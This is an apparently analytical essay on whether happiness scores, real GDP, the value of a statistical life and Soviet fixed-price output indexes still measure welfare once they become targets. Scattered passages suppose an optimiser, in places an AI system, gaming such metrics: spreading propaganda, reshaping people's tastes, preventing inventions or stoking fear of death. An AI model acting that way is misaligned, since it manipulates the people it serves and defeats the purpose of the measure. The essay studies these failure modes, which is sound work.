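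Evidence that people space the steps of the ladder evenly does not show that the steps stay the same size over time. People can space them evenly in both 1959 and 2008 even if the best possible life improves in between, which makes each step larger. Defenders of happiness scores have therefore largely succeeded in justifying their use for the direction of well-measured effects within one society over a few years. To compare distant decades or countries, they still need a way to link the scales. Memories can provide that link for one person over a few years, but most people have no memories of life in another country or century.

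### Happiness as a target

An average happiness score is useful because people usually report roughly what they feel, and they tend to feel better when their lives go better. An optimiser rewarded for the score can make either of these untrue.

The easiest way to raise the score may be to change how people use the scale. If someone whose satisfaction is 7 on a ladder from 0 to 10 comes to believe that the best life open to them is only an 8 on the old scale, they will treat that 8 as the new 10 and report 8.75, although they feel no better. Prati and Senik estimate that the scale contracted in a similar way in France in 2020, by about 3 percent. A government could produce the same effect deliberately by keeping its citizens from learning how well people live abroad.

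Asking people whether life is better than it used to be would detect that trick, but it would make another possible. The corrected index rises whenever people remember the past as worse than they rated it at the time, so an optimiser rewarded for raising it could fill schools and newspapers with stories of past misery. Because the index is chained, one year of successful propaganda would also raise every later figure.

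Even if people report their feelings accurately on a fixed scale, an optimiser could make them content with very little. Philosophers call wants that have shrunk to fit what is available "adaptive preferences". Jon Elster compared this adjustment to the fable of the fox who decides that the grapes he cannot reach are sour. Amartya Sen worried that people living in lasting deprivation may learn to take pleasure in small mercies, and this was one of his reasons for judging lives by what people are able to do.

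Correcting for rescaling would not reveal adaptive preferences, because the person really is content. Not every adaptation is a loss either. Someone who can no longer walk and finds new pursuits has arguably improved their life, while someone who stops wanting an education because her family forbids it has not. To tell these cases apart, we would need to know how the preference arose and what choices the person had, and neither appears in the score. Adaptation also has limits. Prati and Senik note that a famous 1978 study found accident victims significantly less happy than other people, although it is often cited as proof that they fully recover their happiness.

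Robert Nozick's experience machine removes those limits. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), he imagined a machine that could give people any experience they wanted. They would float in a tank with electrodes attached to their brains, convinced they were writing a great novel or making a friend. Nozick thought most people would refuse to plug in for life, because they want to do things and be a certain kind of person, not only to have the experience of doing so.

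Everyone in the machine could truthfully report a happiness of 10. But that happiness would no longer be evidence of friendship or achievement, because the machine would produce it without either. Surveys would already be measuring the feeling correctly, so making them more accurate would not help.

Whether anything has gone wrong depends on what matters. Hedonists hold that only the quality of experience matters, so they can regard the machine as a complete success. They can also reply that people who reject the machine may just dislike giving up the life they know. When the philosopher Felipe De Brigard asked students to imagine that they were already in such a machine, the students were divided about whether to leave.

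People's choices suggest that happiness is most, but not all, of what they want. In a 2012 study that Prati and Senik cite, Daniel Benjamin and his colleagues asked people which of two options would make them happier and which they would choose. The answers matched in about 80 percent of cases.

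## Real GDP in a fully automated economy

Forecasters often use real GDP to describe how much AI could change the world, for example by asking whether growth might reach 30 percent a year. In *GDP and prosperity across technology paths*, Trammell (2026) argues that the future with faster real GDP growth is not necessarily the more prosperous one, though many assume it is. In his examples, real GDP grows more slowly in the better future even though statisticians record every price and quantity perfectly.

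### Growth as a weighted average

Trammell defines real growth, g, as the average growth in the quantities of all goods, weighted by each good's share of spending, s:

g = s₁g₁ + s₂g₂ + …

If a good makes up 20 percent of spending, a 1 percent rise in its quantity adds 0.2 percent to real consumption. A chained Fisher index gives the same result when statisticians update its weights continuously. Trammell leaves out government and trade, and treats real GDP as what people would consume if they saved nothing.

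This average has a clear meaning if everyone has the same unchanging, homothetic tastes. We can then describe those tastes with a utility index U, which is higher for any combination of goods that people prefer, and which doubles when the quantity of every good doubles. Write xᵢ for the quantity of good i and Uᵢ for the extra utility from one more unit of it. People adjust their purchases until prices are proportional to these extra utilities, so

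share of good i = Uᵢxᵢ / (U₁x₁ + U₂x₂ + …)

If people get 1 percent more of everything, U rises by 1 percent of the sum in brackets. By assumption it also rises by 1 percent of U, so the sum must equal U. Putting these shares into the first formula gives

g = (U₁x₁g₁ + U₂x₂g₂ + …) / U = growth of U

Real growth is then the growth of the utility index. Since U depends only on what people consume today, the path the economy took to that level of consumption doesn't affect the index.

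When tastes are not homothetic, measured growth in real GDP depends on the route the economy takes. Suppose satisfaction equals log(music) − 1/food, so people lose interest in extra food faster than in extra music. If f is the quantity of food, food's share of spending is 1/(1 + f). The economy starts with one unit of each good and ends with four of each.

| Order of events | Growth factor while food rises | Growth factor while music rises | Total growth factor |
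|---|---|---|---|
| Food quadruples first | 1.6 | 3.03 | 4.85 |
| Music quadruples first | 1.6 | 2.00 | 3.20 |

If food grows first, music takes 80 percent of spending by the time it starts to grow, so its growth counts for more (4^0.8 = 3.03). If music grows first, it takes only half of spending while it grows (4^0.5 = 2). Real GDP ends 52 percent higher when food grows first, although the two economies have the same tastes and end with the same goods.

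This problem is called path dependence. Charles Hulten analysed it in 1973, and Samuelson and Swamy's *Invariant Economic Index Numbers and Canonical Duality* (1974) surveyed the theory. Trammell thinks most economists have since forgotten the problem. He adds that if technology can develop along any path, only shared, homothetic tastes rule out path dependence. Real tastes differ between people, and the share of spending that goes to each good changes with income even when prices don't.

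### Food and string quartets

In Trammell's main example, an economy at first produces only food, and its output grows 5 percent a year. Then someone invents the string quartet. The number of performances starts at zero and, once it is reasonably large, grows 1 percent a year. Food output continues as before.

Trammell assumes that people can get only a limited amount of satisfaction from any one good. In a simple version of his formula, c units of a good give c/(1 + c) units of satisfaction. Someone with 99 units of food gets 0.99 from it, and no amount of extra food could add more than 0.01, while a first unit of string quartets would add 0.5.

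At that point people spend only about 4 percent of their money on food, because another unit of it is worth so little to them. Real GDP therefore grows by about 0.04 × 5 + 0.96 × 1, or roughly 1.2 percent a year. It would have grown by 5 percent if nobody had invented quartets. As food becomes still more plentiful, its share of spending approaches zero and real GDP growth approaches 1 percent. Over a century, growth of 1 percent a year raises real GDP 2.7-fold, compared with 131-fold at 5 percent.

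Now suppose the quartets disappear again. People lose something they value, so real GDP falls. The economy now has only food, and the same amount as if quartets had never existed, but its real GDP is much lower than it would have been in that case.

This problem differs from new goods bias. Quartets are at first so expensive that nobody buys one, so the index misses no gain at their introduction. Surveys like those behind GDP-B could supply the missing value of goods that arrive free or at a low price, but they would not change this result. Productivity figures and broader welfare measures that use real GDP as an input have the same flaw. Trammell says economists who try to improve GDP through better measurement are trying to measure "a quantity that does not exist", because there is no shared homothetic utility index for GDP to approximate.

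The slowdown resembles Baumol's cost disease, in which industries with slow productivity growth take up a growing share of spending. Economists often cite it as a reason to expect modest growth if AI automates most jobs but not all. In *The ambiguous effect of full automation + new goods on GDP growth*, Trammell (2025) shows that growth can slow even after machines take over every job.

In that example, people consume a single good, and its output grows 2 percent a year. Full automation then raises productivity by 30 percent a year for 14 years and makes a second good possible. People already have enough of the first good that they spend everything extra on the second, so they end up with one unit of the first and 66 of the second. After that, output of the first good doubles every year while productivity in the second stops growing. The first good takes 1/67 of spending, so real GDP grows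 100/67, or 1.5 percent a year. This is slower than before automation, though people are much better off. Without the second good, real GDP would have doubled every year.

Jess Riedel objected in a comment that this is still Baumol's cost disease. He showed that growth would slow in the same way if both goods had been available from the start, because the slowdown comes from the shape of people's tastes. He concluded that AI should be no more likely than earlier technology to reveal such quirks in tastes, so the past remains a reasonable guide. Riedel is right about the cause, but his conclusion depends on more than tastes, because growth also depends on how quickly output of new goods rises compared with output of old ones. Trammell points out that this could change in a very different technological era.

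### When every good becomes free

In Trammell's second model, new goods keep arriving, and each one becomes cheaper until it is free and people can have unlimited amounts of it. Real GDP still grows at a constant rate.

The model has infinitely many goods, each numbered by the date it becomes free. A good's price is proportional to the time left until that date, so a good that will be free in six months costs twice as much as one that will be free in three. Each good can give people at most one unit of satisfaction. With the budget Trammell chose, people buy a good only in the year before it becomes free. The table divides the goods they are paying for into four groups.

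| Time until the good is free | Share of spending | Average annual growth in quantity | Contribution to GDP growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 to 12 months | 11.4% | 878% | 100 points |
| 6 to 9 months | 29.0% | 345% | 100 points |
| 3 to 6 months | 36.1% | 277% | 100 points |
| Under 3 months | 23.6% | 424% | 100 points |

The quantity of a good grows very quickly when it first goes on sale, but people spend little on it. In the last weeks before the good becomes free, its quantity rises towards infinity, but people spend almost nothing on it. The two effects cancel exactly, so real GDP always grows at 400 percent a year. That figure is arbitrary because it depends on how long goods take to go from first sale to free. If they took ten years, it would be 40 percent.

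Trammell compares this to books. Anyone can open as many digital copies of the *Canterbury Tales* as they like, so its output has in effect already exploded. People spend money on new books, which are still scarce. He tentatively suggests that a similar process helps explain why growth in the richest countries has been steady since families became smaller. Before then, world output grew mainly because there were more people to feed and clothe. Since then, it has grown mainly because people have bought new kinds of goods.

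### Countries, decades and possible futures

Trammell accepts that rich countries are usually better places to live than poor ones, and that most people are better off than their great-grandparents were. These facts may seem to conflict with the claim that real GDP is unreliable, but he argues that we can learn little from them about which of two possible futures is better.

He imagines a long list of possible goods, in which output of the nth good grows 5/n percent a year. Output of the first good, food, grows 5 percent a year, and output of the second grows 2.5 percent. If people invent only the first n goods, long-run growth in real GDP is also 5/n percent a year. Inventing five goods instead of one makes everyone better off but cuts growth from 5 percent to 1 percent. Across these possible futures, more prosperity always goes with lower real GDP.

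Even in that world, the usual comparisons would make real GDP look like a good measure, because none of them involves a future in which people invented different things. At any one time, every country can buy the same kinds of goods, and those with higher GDP can afford more of them. From year to year, GDP falls when a bad harvest or a recession cuts output. Over the centuries, both GDP and the number of goods increase.

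The list is deliberately extreme, and Trammell concedes that output of many recent inventions, such as semiconductors, grows faster than output of old goods, such as live music. But he gives two reasons why inventing more goods could slow measured growth. A fixed number of researchers must divide their effort among more products, so each product improves more slowly. And if manufacturers learn mainly by making things, they may find it harder to expand production of a new and expensive good than of one they already make in bulk.

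Trammell thinks the link between real GDP and prosperity is weak across the possible futures of the next twenty years or more. His examples prove that the link can fail, but he doesn't estimate how weak it is, because people would have to agree on how likely each path of technology is. The possibility of failure still matters for an optimiser, because it has to choose between futures. For example, an optimiser rewarded for GDP growth would have a reason to prevent the invention of string quartets.

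In a 2021 post, *What Do GDP Growth Curves Really Mean?*, the AI researcher John Wentworth argued that real GDP growth would look smooth even after a huge jump in AI. Goods that become very cheap almost drop out of the calculation, which leaves the goods that technology did not transform, such as paintings by old masters. He was responding to people who expect AI to change the world gradually because real GDP grew so smoothly through earlier technological revolutions.

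Wentworth's conclusion is too strong as a general rule, because a chained index counts a good's growth while its price is falling. In the food-and-computers example, people always spend half their money on computers, so a jump in computer output would show up clearly in real GDP. The conclusion holds only if people spend a shrinking share of their money on whatever AI makes cheap, as they do on food in Trammell's example.

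Wentworth preferred valuing today's output at 1960 prices to see how strange the present would look to someone from 1960. Trammell disagreed, arguing that if we had a cheap way to make caviar and a car that runs on it, GDP measured at the old price of caviar could grow enormously without the world looking very different.

### A loop that ends where it began

Wentworth's later post, *Some Unorthodox Ways To Achieve High GDP Growth*, describes an economy that returns exactly to its starting point while its real GDP rises 25-fold.

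| Year | Purchases of A | Purchases of B | Total spending | Real GDP compared with the year before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 at $1 each | 1 at $10 | $20 | – |
| 2 | 1 at $1 | 10 at $10 each | $101 | 5.05 times as high |
| 3 | 1 at $10 | 10 at $1 each | $20 | Unchanged |
| 4 | 10 at $10 each | 1 at $1 | $101 | 5.05 times as high |
| 5 | 10 at $1 each | 1 at $10 | $20 | Unchanged |

In year 2, people switch from the cheap good to the expensive one. At unchanged prices, the value of output rises from $20 to $101, a factor of 5.05. In year 3, the prices swap but the quantities stay the same, so real GDP does not change. The same two steps then happen in reverse, which raises real GDP by another factor of 5.05, to 25.5 times its original level. The government could repeat this cycle forever, multiplying real GDP by 25.5 each time.

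Measuring more often would not help, because prices and quantities never change at the same time. A fixed-price index would return to its starting value but would bring back the problems that Whelan found with old base years.

Nobody with fixed tastes would freely make these purchases. In year 2, people buy one unit of A and ten of B for $101, when ten of A and one of B would have cost $20. In year 4, they buy ten of A and one of B for $101, when the year 2 combination would have cost $20. If their tastes were fixed and they chose freely, they would have to prefer each combination to the other, which is impossible.

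Something has to push people into these purchases, such as a change in tastes or a government mandate. The post jokingly suggests that a government could overpay for different goods in rotation, and estimates that $100 billion of such spending would add about 0.15 percentage points a year to American growth. A commenter points out that traders could buy each good when it was cheap and sell it when it was expensive, evening out the prices. The trick therefore works best with services and perishable goods.

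Trammell's examples don't require mandates, and neither does a loop, in which quantities return to where they started. In the food-and-music example, food quadruples, then music quadruples, then food falls back to one unit, and finally music does too. Real GDP changes by factors of 1.6, 3.03, 1/1.6 and 1/2, so it ends 52 percent higher, even though people have the same tastes throughout and always buy what they like best. A sizeable false gain can therefore arise without anyone intending it, though mandates allow a much larger one.

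### When tastes change

Path dependence becomes harder to avoid when tastes also change. People's choices can show which goods they prefer at a given time, but not whether they are happier after their tastes change. When Fisher and Shell extended the theory of the cost-of-living index to changing tastes in 1968, they therefore judged the old and new situations by a single set of tastes. They chose the current ones, arguing that practical questions about the cost of living call for "current, not base-year tastes".

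Baqaee and Burstein (2021), in *Welfare and Output with Income Effects and Taste Shocks*, turn this principle into a measure of welfare. They calculate how much income would have had to change, at the old prices, to make someone with today's tastes as well off as they are now. To do this, they weight each past price change by the share of the budget that today's consumer would have spent on that good at the prices of the time.

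Suppose the price of health care doubles while other prices stay the same. As people grow older and richer, the share of their money they spend on health care rises steadily from 10 to 50 percent. For simplicity, assume the price change itself does not affect this share.

| Tastes used | Rise in the cost of living |
|---|---|
| Original tastes (10 percent on health care) | 7% |
| Tastes at each moment (chained index) | 23% |
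| Current tastes (50 percent on health care) | 41% |

The chained index weights early price rises by the spending of people who cared little about health care, so it reflects only about half of the shift in tastes. In general, a chained index overstates the welfare gain, judged by current tastes, when tastes shift toward goods that are getting more expensive, and understates it when they shift toward goods that are getting cheaper.

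Estimates of welfare growth over decades can depend heavily on why people changed what they bought. American productivity grew 60 percent between 1947 and 2014, according to Baqaee and Burstein, and would have grown 78 percent if the mix of industries had stayed as it was in 1947. The measured 60 percent needs no correction for this shift if people were only responding to prices, but if rising incomes and changing tastes caused the entire move towards industries with slow productivity growth, the figure relevant to welfare is 47 percent.

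Baqaee and Burstein also modelled the Covid-19 recession, in which people lost hours of work and their tastes changed at the same time. If tastes change first, output then falls in industries whose products people already want less, and real consumption drops by about 10 percent. If tastes also return to normal before output does, those industries have more weight as their output recovers, and real consumption rises by about 16 percent. It can end up as much as 6 percent higher than before the recession, although every price and quantity is back where it was.

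Measuring gains by current tastes makes sense for someone looking back. It is a poor guide for an optimiser that can influence what people want, because the optimiser will have partly shaped the tastes that are current when its plan ends. It could make some product almost free and then persuade people to want little else, and the gain would be enormous when measured by their new tastes. Ruan (2026), in *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics*, also warns that AI systems could become very good at satisfying wants they helped to create. Measuring by the original tastes would remove this incentive, but it would also ignore any improvement in what people have learned to value.

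Goods that do not exist yet make the choice more awkward. The usual theory assumes that people have always had preferences about every future invention, an assumption Fisher and Shell found uncomfortable. Someone may start buying a product because its price fell or because they changed their mind about it, and these two explanations can imply very different welfare gains.

### Robots that build robots

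Despite these problems, there is a good case that full automation would make measured growth explode. Suppose robots can produce everything, including more robots. There are K robots, and each can build A new ones in a year. If the economy devotes a fraction s of its capacity to building robots, it adds sAK robots a year, so the number of robots grows at the rate

sAK / K = sA

If each robot can build two more in a year and half of them do so, the number of robots doubles every year. With homothetic tastes, real GDP also doubles every year, even without further inventions. If technology also improves, A rises and growth speeds up.

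Trammell uses animal reproduction rates to estimate how high A could go. Some octopuses can multiply 250,000-fold in a year, given enough natural resources. He thinks robots could eventually do better, because an octopus egg has to build the whole animal by itself, while robot makers could divide the work among many specialised factories.

He also considers the argument that if machines could do everything people do a hundred times faster, they could fit the next thousand years of economic history into ten. But some research cannot go faster just because more machines work on it. The machines might also take a different direction and invent many more new goods, in which case people could be better off while real GDP grew more slowly.

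Trammell finds both arguments powerful, but his forecast is extremely wide. He thinks it likely that machines will eventually be able to produce everything, or at least adequate substitutes for everything. If so, his central case is peak growth about a million to ten million times today's rate, with a 50 percent chance that it lies between ten times and a trillion times today's rate. He also gives about a one in three chance that something in fixed supply, such as natural beaches, historical artefacts or human company, will hold real GDP back before growth has risen more than tenfold. Overall, he puts the chance that growth never exceeds ten times its current rate at one half:

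⅓ + ¼ × ⅔ = ½

This range is wide partly because it is unclear what people will want. At 30 percent annual growth, real GDP would rise about 700-fold in 25 years. Trammell says this increase is in some sense larger than the gap between bare subsistence and a middle-class life, and that he has no idea how people that rich would choose between more of the same goods and new kinds of goods.

Real GDP could grow slowly even if output of everything people buy today exploded, because new and scarcer goods could take over their spending. Output in a single sector can already explode, as the 27-fold growth in AI GDP reported by Korinek and McKelvey shows. Real GDP could also grow quickly without this being good news. For example, if rented beaches were holding growth back, a government could make real GDP explode by banning people from renting them.

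Trammell doubts that any single number can replace real GDP. He suggests tracking energy consumption to measure how fast civilisation is using up the universe's resources. He thinks real GDP may be a fair guide to how fast the world seems to be changing, if people give goods attention in proportion to what they spend on them. He prefers to measure how well off people are with an approach based on what they pay to stay alive.

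### The value of staying alive

Nathan Rothschild was the richest man in the world when he died in 1836, at 58, of an infection that ten dollars' worth of antibiotics could probably cure today. Trammell and Jones (2026), in *When GDP Misleads*, use his case to argue that new goods can matter more than greater quantities of old ones. They propose measuring such gains with the value of a statistical life, which is the amount people will pay to avoid a small risk of death, divided by that risk. If workers demand an extra $1,000 a year to take a job with one more death per 10,000 workers each year, the value is $10 million.

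Write W for the satisfaction a person expects from the rest of their life, compared with being dead, and m for the extra satisfaction they get from one more dollar. Suppose W is 1,000 and m is 0.0001. A one in 10,000 chance of death then costs the person 0.1 units of satisfaction, which is worth $1,000 to them. In general

value of a statistical life = W / m, so W = value of a statistical life × m

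Nobody can observe m, but people's saving shows how fast it changes. Someone can spend a dollar now, or save it and spend slightly more next year. They will save until the two options are equally attractive. If the interest rate is 5 percent and people discount next year's satisfaction by 1 percent just because it comes later, the value of an extra dollar must fall by about 4 percent a year. Combining the two steps gives

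growth of W = growth of the value of a statistical life + time preference − interest rate

The formula needs no price index because inflation makes both the value of a statistical life and the interest rate rise faster, and the two effects cancel. The formula also needs no list of new goods or assumption of homothetic tastes, because anything that makes life more worth living should raise what people will pay to stay alive.

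Trammell and Jones found that lifetime satisfaction in the United States may have risen more than fivefold since 1940. The conventional method, which uses a fixed formula to convert real consumption into satisfaction, shows it only about doubling. This method assumes that a given amount of real consumption is equally satisfying whatever goods are available. In *Utility Growth and the VSL*, Trammell argues that this assumption cannot be right, because unlimited amounts of everything on sale in London in 1500 would leave a typical person worse off than enough of what is on sale there today.

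In an early version, Trammell and Jones break the calculation down by period and set time preference at 1 percent a year. With their main data, they estimate a gain of about sevenfold.

| Period | Growth in value of a statistical life | Interest rate | Growth in lifetime satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1940–1950 | 10.6% | 1.5% | 10.1% |
| 1950–1960 | 3.2% | 3.1% | 1.1% |
| 1960–1970 | 11.5% | 5.2% | 7.4% |
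| 1970–1980 | 9.6% | 7.5% | 3.0% |
| 1980–2024 | 3.4% | 4.9% | −0.5% |

The whole gain comes before 1980. Taken literally, the last row means that life became about 20 percent less satisfying during the years that brought home computers, mobile phones and the internet, which are the kind of new goods the method should capture. The data may be to blame, because the figures up to 1980 come from one study of young men's wages, while the 2024 figure is a government estimate for the whole population. Trammell worries that little can be learned by joining them. Payson, Dwyer and Payson (2026), in *The True Value of, the Value of a Statistical Life*, object more generally that researchers take the median of widely differing estimates and so give a false impression of agreement.

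The choice of interest rate matters even more, because one percentage point compounds to a factor of about 2.3 over 84 years. Trammell and Jones normally add one point to the rate on US Treasury bills, since investors accept a lower return on these bills because they are so safe and easy to sell. In a version that assumes the value of life rises in proportion to income, the Treasury bill rate alone gives a 12-fold gain in lifetime satisfaction since 1940. Adding one point gives a fivefold gain, and adding two gives about a twofold gain. Adding four gives a fall of more than half.

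Even if the numbers are right, people may pay more to avoid death for reasons other than a better life. They may have stopped believing in heaven or come to overestimate the dangers of certain jobs. Savers may also have feared a depression that never came, in which case the value of an extra dollar fell faster than interest rates suggest. Trammell treats the result as slight evidence for each of these explanations, as well as for a large rise in satisfaction. That seems about right, so the fivefold figure is too uncertain to support precise conclusions.

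These alternative explanations also show how an optimiser could exploit the measure, for example by making people more frightened of death so that they pay more for safety.

### The value of life after automation

Trammell and Jones suggest that benefits of AI that GDP misses may appear in the value of a statistical life. Pethokoukis, in *Measuring human welfare in the Age of AI*, thinks this method could be especially useful in periods of rapid change. But full automation would disrupt everything the method relies on.

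Researchers estimate the value of life largely from the extra pay that people demand for dangerous work. If machines did all such work, this wage data would be the first evidence to disappear. Researchers could instead study what people pay for safer cars or medical treatment, but they would have to link those estimates to the old ones, as with the figures for 1980 and 2024. They could also use surveys, but people would again be answering questions about imaginary payments.

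Much lower death rates would cause a different problem. In principle, the formula still works if people live for centuries, as long as they face some small risks and can pay to reduce them. But W covers a person's entire remaining life, so it rises when life gets longer as well as when it gets better. A medicine that doubled lifespans could raise W a great deal without making daily life any better. To separate the effect of longer life from that of better life, researchers would need to know how people value years in the distant future, which depends heavily on time preference.

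Values for small risks may also be a poor guide to very large changes. *The Value of Health and Longevity* estimates that a permanent 1 percent cut in cancer deaths would be worth nearly $500 billion to Americans, and a complete cure about $50 trillion, roughly a hundred times as much. Scaling the value in proportion may be reasonable for one disease, but it is much less reasonable for the end of ageing, because people would then plan their work, saving and families quite differently.

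Interest rates could be the most serious problem. In an economy where robots double every year, lending might earn close to 100 percent a year, and the value of life might rise at about the same rate. The growth of satisfaction would then depend on the small difference between two large numbers. If the value of life grew 100 percent a year, the interest rate was 98 percent, and time preference was 1 percent, satisfaction would grow 3 percent a year. An error of 4 points in either of the first two figures could turn that growth into a fall.

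The formula also assumes that savers are right on average about how much an extra dollar will be worth to them. It uses their saving to link one year to the next, much as memories link happiness scores. But savers have little basis for predicting what an extra dollar will be worth to them after a transformation that nobody has lived through.

Finally, the method works only if an extra dollar of spending is worth something to people. Trammell and Jones suppose that it is already worth nothing to Jeff Bezos. If automation put everyone in that position, m would be zero and W/m would have no finite value, however good or bad people's lives were.

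## Soviet industrial output as a plan target

From 1928 to 1950, the Soviet government judged most of its factories by an index of real output and paid bonuses to those that met their targets. The index valued goods at fixed prices, which officials called the "unchanged prices of 1926/27". By this measure, industrial production rose more than elevenfold, while most independent estimates put the rise between threefold and sevenfold. In *Prices, Planners, and Producers*, Harrison (1998) used the planners' files to work out how the system operated and why officials failed to repair it.

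### Adding up coal and lathes

Gosplan, the state planning commission, could set targets for coal in tons and for electricity in kilowatt-hours. But most factories made many different products, and the planners could track only a few of them in physical units, so they set most targets as a total value in roubles.

The planners valued output at the prices of one past year so that a factory could not reach its target just by charging more. With current prices this would have been easy, because the general price level rose between threefold and fivefold from 1928 to 1937. They used these plan prices only to set targets and report results, not for actual sales.

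Before 1928, statisticians used 1913 prices. One of them, A. I. Rotshtein, complained that this meant estimating what it would have cost in 1913 to make products that nobody had invented by then. The new base year, 1926/27, soon had the same problem. In 1934 Moscow approved more than 39,000 plan prices, about 17,000 of them for machinery, and few of the listed products matched anything made in the base year.

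### What a new lathe was worth in 1926

A new product received a "1926/27" price based on its cost when mass production began, or on its average price over the first three months. The factory calculated this price itself. It was usually high because the first units are expensive to make and costs had risen since 1926.

Suppose a factory has made the same lathe since 1926/27, when its price was 100 roubles. The cost of making each lathe has since doubled to 200 roubles, but its plan price is still 100. To meet a target of 10,000 roubles, the factory must make 100 lathes and spend 20,000 roubles.

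The factory then launches a new model. The first few cost 400 roubles each to make, and 400 becomes the plan price. Once the workers have learned the job, the new lathe costs 200 to make, the same as the old one. The factory now meets its target with 25 lathes and spends 5,000 roubles. If the new lathe is no better than the old one, real output has fallen by three-quarters while the index has stayed the same.

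Real plan prices behaved much like this. In 1935 the output of heavy industry, where new products were common, was 25.1 billion roubles at "unchanged" prices and 25.6 billion at current prices, so the supposedly fixed prices had kept pace with inflation. In the food industry, which changed its products slowly, output was 6.6 billion roubles at "unchanged" prices and 16.5 billion at current prices.

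In 1934, officials noticed that the plan prices of new metal products were often at least four or five times the prices of equivalent imports. For metal products in general, the ratio to American prices was about 1.5. Some of this difference was probably real, since complex machines tend to be relatively expensive in less developed countries.

The system also rewarded factories for relaunching an old product with trivial changes, which the economist Joseph Berliner called "simulated innovation". Harrison found no direct evidence of this before 1950, and an American study of Soviet machinery found that factories often kept the same model in production for years. Nobody knows how often factories faked new models in the early decades.

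Fixed prices prevented factories from inflating their results by raising the price of an existing product. This would have been far easier than the alternatives. Managers who falsified their reports risked harsh punishment, and those who hid spare capacity to get an easier target lost their bonuses in the meantime. To inflate their results, factories had to introduce a new product or at least a convincing imitation of one, and either took effort.

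### The reform of 1935

By 1933 many statisticians wanted a new base year, but the government told Gosplan to find a way to keep using the old one. From 1935 factories had to divide a new product's starting price by the factor by which the price of a similar existing product had risen since 1926/27.

In the example, the old lathe's price has doubled from 100 to 200, so the new lathe's plan price should be 400 / 2 = 200. This removes the effect of inflation but not the high cost of early production, so the factory would still need only 50 lathes to meet its target.

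Even this partial correction failed, because the factory chose which existing product to compare the new one with. Suppose it had launched a drill in 1934 with a plan price of 300, and the drill still sold for 300. A comparison with the drill would show no price increase, so the new lathe could keep its plan price of 400. The lathe could then serve as the comparison for the next new product.

Officials could not easily correct past mistakes either. They had ruled that a revision of plan prices should not normally change any ministry's total output by more than 1 percent, because a larger change would have required revising growth figures already published. They could cut the inflated price of furniture only because they were also raising prices for sawn timber and plywood. In 1937 they ordered lower plan prices for leather shoes, then let the ministry reverse the order because its total would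 have fallen too far.

Soviet planners wanted an accurate measure of what factories produced. But the growth figures became a record of the government's success, which gave its statisticians a reason to leave known errors in place.

### Abolition and return

A review that began in 1947 found that current prices were 25 times plan prices in some branches of light industry and food, but equal to plan prices in shipbuilding. A rouble's worth of ships at current prices therefore added 25 times as much to measured output as a rouble's worth of some consumer goods.

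Nikolai Voznesensky, the head of Gosplan, decided to set targets in current wholesale prices. Statisticians would use a price index to convert each factory's results back to the prices in its plan, so that no factory could meet its target by charging more. The new system began in 1949, though the 1926/27 prices remained in use until the end of 1950 to complete the five-year plan. I. Pisarev, one of the officials who drafted the change, dissented and proposed a new set of fixed prices based on 1950.

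Voznesensky lost his post in March 1949 and was later executed. From 1953 the planners again used fixed prices, this time those of 1952. Harrison could not establish why and calls the explanations speculative. One reason may be that Voznesensky's system depended on a trustworthy price index, whose compilers would also have had to decide how much better each new product was than the old one. The system would have confiscated gains from inflated prices only when the government revised wholesale prices, which it did in 1936, 1949 and 1966.

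### The Gerschenkron effect

The official growth figures would have been high even if every factory had reported its output honestly, because they used early prices. Whelan's calculations for American GDP in 1998 show the same pattern, which is called the Gerschenkron effect after the economist Alexander Gerschenkron. In a 1951 study of Soviet machinery, Gerschenkron also calculated how much American machinery output had grown between 1899 and 1939. *A Critique of CIA Estimates of Soviet Performance from the Gerschenkron Perspective* (Dikhanov 1999) gives his results, with output in 1899 set at 100.

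| Prices used | US machinery output in 1939 | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1899 | 1,542 | 7.1% |
| 1939 | 198 | 1.7% |

The Fisher index for these figures would be about 553, but Gerschenkron saw "nothing meaningful, let alone 'ideal'" in such an average. He thought economists should accept that the two sets of prices produce different results.

Dikhanov suggests that the base year could explain much of the disagreement over Soviet growth. Between 1913 and 1950, Soviet industry grew 7.2 percent a year according to official figures and 3.7 percent according to the CIA. That gap is smaller than the one between Gerschenkron's two figures for American machinery. But machinery is an extreme case, and prices and output changed less unevenly across industry as a whole.

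A better test compares the official index with independent estimates that also use early prices. Harrison's *Soviet Industrial Production, 1928 to 1955* (2000) collects the figures. The estimates for all industry come from G. Warren Nutter, and those for machinery come from Richard Moorsteen. Both sets cover only civilian goods.

| Growth from 1928 to 1955, as a factor | All industry | Machinery |
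|---|---|---|
| Independent estimate at 1955 prices | 4.6 | 18 |
| Independent estimate at 1928 prices | 6.8 | 61 |
| Official index, corrected for small workshops | 17 | 86 |

The correction is needed because the official figure for 1928 left out small workshops, whose work later moved into factories. For industry as a whole, using 1928 prices instead of 1955 prices multiplies measured growth by 1.5, and the official index is 2.5 times the index in 1928 prices. For machinery, the change of prices multiplies measured growth by 3.4, and the official index is 1.4 times the index in 1928 prices. The base year therefore explains most of the gap between the official index and the index in 1955 prices for machinery, but less than half of it for industry as a whole.

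### Hidden inflation

Economists call the remaining gap hidden inflation, because the index counted price increases as extra output. Western specialists generally rejected outright fabrication as the explanation. Harrison estimates that hidden inflation between 1928 and 1955 was 150 to 200 percent for all industry, so official growth was 2.5 to 3 times too high. For machinery he estimates 100 to 160 percent, all of it after 1937. The machinery estimate also includes part of the Gerschenkron effect, because he compares the official index with Fisher indexes.

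The table shows several of the rival series, with 1927/28 set at 100. The Russian economist Grigorii Khanin, with Vasily Selyunin, publicly attacked the official figures in 1987.

| Estimate of industrial output | 1937 | 1940 | 1950 | 1955 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official | 446 | 646 | 1,119 | 2,065 |
| Hodgman (civilian industry) | 371 | 430 | 646 | – |
| Nutter | 279 | 312 | 385 | 608 |
| Moorsteen and Powell | 267 | 318 | 415 | 674 |
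| Khanin | – | 346 | – | – |

Estimates of national income differ just as much. Officially it rose 8.4-fold between 1928 and 1950, while Abram Bergson estimated, at later prices, that it rose about 2.4-fold, and Khanin estimated only 1.7-fold. Bergson also found that national income rose 2.75-fold between 1928 and 1937 at 1928 prices, but only 1.62-fold at 1937 prices.

Soviet industry grew quickly even by sceptical estimates. *Industrial Growth* (Nutter, Borenstein and Kaufman, 1962) puts growth between 1928 and 1955 at 6.5 percent a year, excluding territory gained in the war, compared with 3.8 percent in the United States. *Aggregative Growth Trends* (Nutter, Borenstein and Kaufman, 1962) estimates that output of textiles and similar goods grew 3.3 percent a year and output of consumer durables 18.7 percent, so the average depends heavily on the prices used to combine them.

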